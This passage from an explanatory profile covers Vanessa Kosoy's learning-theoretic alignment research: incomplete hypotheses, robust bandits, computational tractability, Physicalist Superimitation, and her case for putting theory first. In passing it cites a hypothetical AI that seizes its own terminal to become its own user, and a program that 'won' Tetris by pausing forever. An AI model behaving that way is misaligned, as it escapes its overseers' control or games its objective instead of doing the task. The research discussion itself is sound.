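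She had also planned an internship to bring researchers to Israel for a short time, but in October 2023 she postponed it indefinitely because of the war and suggested that anyone interested apply to MATS instead. During his time on the project, Szucs applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to the interpretation of quantum physics and helped to widen the pool of future applicants. In *Announcement learning theory online course*, Gergely and Kōshin invited people with undergraduate mathematics to six weeks of online lectures, at four hours a week. Szucs taught the course, which ALTER ran with the Monastic Academy. It covered the classical learning theory that newcomers need before studying Kosoy's work.

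In February 2025 Kosoy tried to set up her own training programme. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025), she proposed to pay two to four people, typically doctoral students or postdocs, a stipend from the end of May to the end of August. They would spend two weeks together in Israel or Europe and work online for the rest, with weekly calls. Most projects would write up in full an idea that she had only sketched, perhaps with proofs of the basic results. Topics included metacognitive agents, which reason about their own reasoning, and further work on string machines. Such write-ups would also help a grantmaker like Habryka, who had been unable to find anyone to explain the agenda to him.

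Interest was modest, and Kosoy asked people who had decided against applying what had put them off. One said he was waiting until he had taken the learning theory course. She eventually had to cancel the programme for lack of money and referred applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship, a summer research programme in which she was a mentor. She worked with Matthias Mayer there in 2025, and separately with Jean-Marie Droz on "ambidistributions", one of the topics on her project list.

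She signed up as a PIBBSS mentor again for the summer of 2026 and kept the same entry requirements, including the original theorems. This time, exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if the group had the money.

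## What is she working on now, and why does she put theory first?

On her LessWrong profile, Kosoy describes her doctoral research in Shay Moran's group at the Technion and her work for CORAL and ALTER as "one and the same". Before the doctorate, she did a master's in computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Shai Shalev-Shwartz supervised her thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024). She finished it in May 2024, a few months after she talked to Petillo, which probably explains why she mentioned only a bachelor's degree to him.

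The thesis and the papers that followed brought her ideas to academic learning theorists. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the thesis work in 2025, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted one of her papers that year and another in 2026. Referees at both venues check whether theorems are correct and new, but not whether they will help with alignment. By October 2026 she was on the senior editorial board of the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal. Marcus Hutter, whose AIXI first drew her to the subject, is on its advisory board.

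### Predicting with incomplete hypotheses

In all these papers, the learner's hypotheses can rule some events out and leave the rest open. The simplest case has no rewards or probabilities. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment later, but the driver chooses among the remaining possibilities, and the learner has no reliable theory of the driver. A hypothesis h therefore gives a set h(x) of possible next events for each situation x. The learner also answers with a set, α. If h* is the true hypothesis and y is what happens next, the answer is correct when

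y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

So the learner's set must contain the actual event and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Without the second condition, the learner could answer "anything" every time. For example, if a file of Python code starts with "2=", the next character has to be another "=". The answer "= or 3" is wrong, even though "=" does come next.

The learner sees only what happens, so it isn't told when its set was too wide. This can make learning much slower. Suppose there are 1,024 situations and two events, 0 and 1. Both are possible everywhere except in one unknown situation, where only 1 can occur. In ordinary online learning, a learner with 1,024 hypotheses can limit itself to 10 mistakes, because each mistake can rule out half of the hypotheses that remain. Here a mistake may rule out only one, so the learner could make as many as 1,023.

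In ordinary online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proved that ambiguous learning adds exactly one more possibility, growth of about √N, or roughly 100 mistakes over 10,000 rounds. Her proof uses a version of the Littlestone dimension, a standard complexity measure, which Moran and three colleagues developed for hypotheses that leave some cases undefined. The theorem assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true and that nothing that hypothesis rules out ever happens.

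### A game against an adversary

An agent has to act as well as predict. Kosoy studies this through the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", without knowing how well each pays. In the standard problem, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over outcomes. In her version, each arm has a credal set, and an adversary can choose a different distribution from it in every round.

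Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the game step by step. First, the adversary picks a true hypothesis h*, which assigns a credal set h*(x) to every arm x. The learner knows the list of hypotheses but not which one is true. Then, on each of T rounds:

1. The learner picks an arm x_t.
2. The adversary picks a distribution P_t from the set h*(x_t).
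3. Chance draws an outcome y_t from P_t, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x_t, y_t), where r is a known function.

An arm's guaranteed value is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in its set. V* is the highest guaranteed value among the arms. The learner's regret is

R_T = T·V* − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

If V* is 0.5 and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the benchmark is 5,000, so a learner that earns 4,900 on average has a regret of 100. Kosoy's thesis gives an algorithm whose regret grows like √T for a class of these games that includes a well-known type of ordinary bandit.

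In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended the theory to richer problems, including ones where the agent must take a sequence of actions. One of their examples is a robot that cleans and cooks around people. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's own movements fairly well, but people may react to the robot in ways that are hard to predict. An exact model of such a world would need an astronomical number of states.

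Their learner relies on partial descriptions instead, and it benefits from the most favourable one that is true. Suppose a self-driving car has two hypotheses, both true, "other drivers may do anything" and "other drivers never reverse on a motorway". If the car has low regret, its average reward will eventually be at least about what the second hypothesis guarantees.

The analysis rests on the idea that an action should either earn close to the benchmark or produce evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy define a quantity that measures how much a learner may have to lose while learning little, and they use it to bound regret from above and below. The bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn with regret that grows as T raised to some power below 1. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

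### Making the learner fast enough to run

Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak, also of CORAL, addressed the question of running time in October 2026. In the case they solved, the arms and outcomes are points in balls of any dimension, and the reward depends linearly on both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, if an outcome consists of two numbers, a hypothesis might fix their average total for each arm and let the adversary choose the split. The solutions of the equations must also do more than touch the edge of the ball.

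Their warm-up method keeps a region of arm and outcome combinations that it treats as possible. The region starts small and grows. For each arm, the learner finds the lowest reward within the region, and it plays the arm where this is highest. This choice is optimistic because the region may leave out bad outcomes that the learner hasn't seen yet. The learner plays the arm *n* times and averages the outcomes, which cuts the noise to about 1/√n. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Otherwise the reward was roughly what the learner expected, and the loss is at most about 1/√n per round. The region is enlarged only about log *n* times. Each enlargement adds up to *n* to the total loss, while the other rounds together add about T/√n, and setting *n* to T^(2/3) balances the two.

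The improved method checks the average after every outcome and moves on as soon as the evidence against the region is strong enough. It also chooses arms by a score that penalises outcomes far from the region instead of ignoring them. This reduces the regret to about √T. At T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464, so the average loss per round falls from about 0.046 to 0.01. No learner can improve on √T by more than constant or logarithmic factors, because the game includes an ordinary bandit problem that has the same limit. Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds.

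Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one:

| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Fast, regret about √T |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Fast, regret about √T |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| General flat-sided solid | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
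| Ball | Ball | Arm and outcome multiply each other | NP-hard |

A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The possible probabilities for a finite list of events form a simplex, so the fast method excludes some very natural problems. In the three hard cases, finding the best arm would be hard even if the true hypothesis were known. Kosoy and Pathak also built an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

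### What the theory still lacks

In her funding request, Kosoy named compositional learning, metacognitive agents and multi-agent theory as CORAL's main research areas. Compositional learning concerns worlds built from simpler parts. She told Petillo that training a neural network is sometimes provably infeasible, even when the network could represent the right answer. Yet networks learn well from text, sound and images, so real data must have some shared structure that helps them learn. A theory of that structure might explain why deep learning works, or lead to competing algorithms with guarantees.

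Kosoy expects a theory of metacognitive agents to cover logical uncertainty, the avoidance of traps, and AI that improves itself.

The multi-agent work addresses the grain of truth problem in game theory. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that learns well against everything on the list may not be on it, so if Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption is false. Credal sets could help, because Bob would need only a partial description of Alice.

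### An AI that finds its user

Kosoy also has a specific proposal for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, which she described to Petillo as inverse reinforcement learning "on steroids". In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what people want from what they do. Simple versions assume that people act perfectly on perfect information. In these versions, it is also hard to define who the user is. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, an essay on why alignment is difficult, gives the example of a machine that serves whoever has access to its terminal, and so could seize the terminal and become its own user.

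Kosoy instead treats the user as a computation that the universe is running. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define the bridge transform, an operation that roughly determines which computations the universe runs under a given hypothesis. The AI then identifies which of these computations are agents and uses causal relationships to find its user among them. It can consider the user's thoughts as well as behaviour, and it models the user as an imperfect learner.

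The bridge transform has a precise definition, but Kosoy called the proposal as a whole "semi-formal". Nobody has proved that the AI would find the right user, infer that person's values correctly or refrain from manipulating them, or that a computer could do all this in a reasonable time. Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the underlying physicalist theory is that a physicalist agent can never prefer that fewer computations run, whereas people would rather some things, such as a mind in agony, didn't exist. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

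*The hard core of alignment* also objects that very few people understand the assumptions of computational superimitation, a newer form of the proposal, well enough to question them. It warns against Kosoy and Appel deciding on their own that they have solved alignment and then building a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she does hope to build one on this basis, but only after the theory is much further developed and researchers have tested its assumptions mathematically and on scaled-down models. Even then, she would do so only if waiting had become infeasible because another project was about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause.

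She would support a global moratorium that applied to CORAL too. Without one, she doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus. Somebody would have to judge when her conditions are met, and in a race that person would be under pressure to conclude that the theory is ready.

### The case for theory

Kosoy mainly argues that measurements of today's AI are unreliable guides to AI beyond the tested range. A trend can hold for years and then break, either because behaviour changes abruptly or because developers switch to different algorithms. She compared relying on such measurements to looking one step ahead when the cliff is three steps away.

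She also compared AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict conditions that nobody has measured. She said people in AI argue as if they had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and could debate the cause forever. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so theorists can study them before anyone builds them.

She saw several ways for the theory to become useful. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning or use it to design new algorithms. They could also prove results about simple algorithms and build practical ones by analogy, as engineers did when they based deep Q-learning on an older method that has a mathematical theory. She wants experiments too, and planned to set up an experimental group that would work closely with her. But she thought alignment had too few theorists for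 experimenters to work with, so extra effort should go into theory first.

Kosoy answers the objection that trial and error built modern AI by saying that the method requires people to survive the errors: "once everyone is dead, the trial is over." She agrees that researchers found many of the important details of neural networks by trying things out, and she expected companies to fix problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) well enough for business.

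This argument is convincing if people can't recover from the first serious failure, but less so if dangerous systems fail in smaller ways first and people learn from those failures. When she spoke to Petillo, her examples came from toy settings, such as a program that "won" at Tetris by pausing forever. AI agents now work for long periods on real computer systems, so developers have far more failures to study.

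Her work with Pathak supports both sides. In it, a small change in the shape of the problem turns an easy task into an intractable one, and a trend measured on the easy version would give no warning of this. But for the same reason, a guarantee proved for a simplified problem may not carry over to the one engineers face. *The hard core of alignment*, although it comes from within agent foundations, concedes that the field may have dismissed some practical methods too hastily. One such method, rewarding a model for good reasoning as well as good results, is hard to study theoretically, but that is little reason to expect it to fail.

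### Whether there is time

MIRI turned to outreach and policy because it expected dangerous AI to arrive before the theory was ready. Kosoy did not take part in this change. She told Petillo that if regulation succeeds in delaying dangerous AI, "it's only buying us time", and that theory is the most important use of that time. This is a good reason for some people to work on theory whatever happens with policy, but a weaker reason to put theory ahead of policy. If dangerous AI is close, an unfinished theory will not help unless somebody delays the AI long enough for researchers to finish the theory.

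Her confidence also rested on her view, around the start of 2024, that AI posing an existential risk was still "multiple decades" away. At the time, she thought predictions of AGI within ten years were "a little extreme". Her more recent statements are more urgent. When recruiting fellows for summer 2026, she called her agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem, though she didn't say how many years she thought were left.

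AI has made mathematical research faster. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. By the autumn, AI was contributing to Kosoy's theorems. According to the disclosure in Kosoy and Pathak's paper, the work grew out of months of brainstorming with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the hardness results and the T^(2/3) bound, with some help from GPT in finding earlier research. GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the pair's notes and guidelines. By December, AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

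This weakens the argument that theory takes too long, at least for proving theorems. Choosing what to prove is a separate problem, and no proof can show that a formal definition of a user's values matches what the user cares about. Faster mathematics may also bring dangerous AI closer. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in AI for mathematics partly because people see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.
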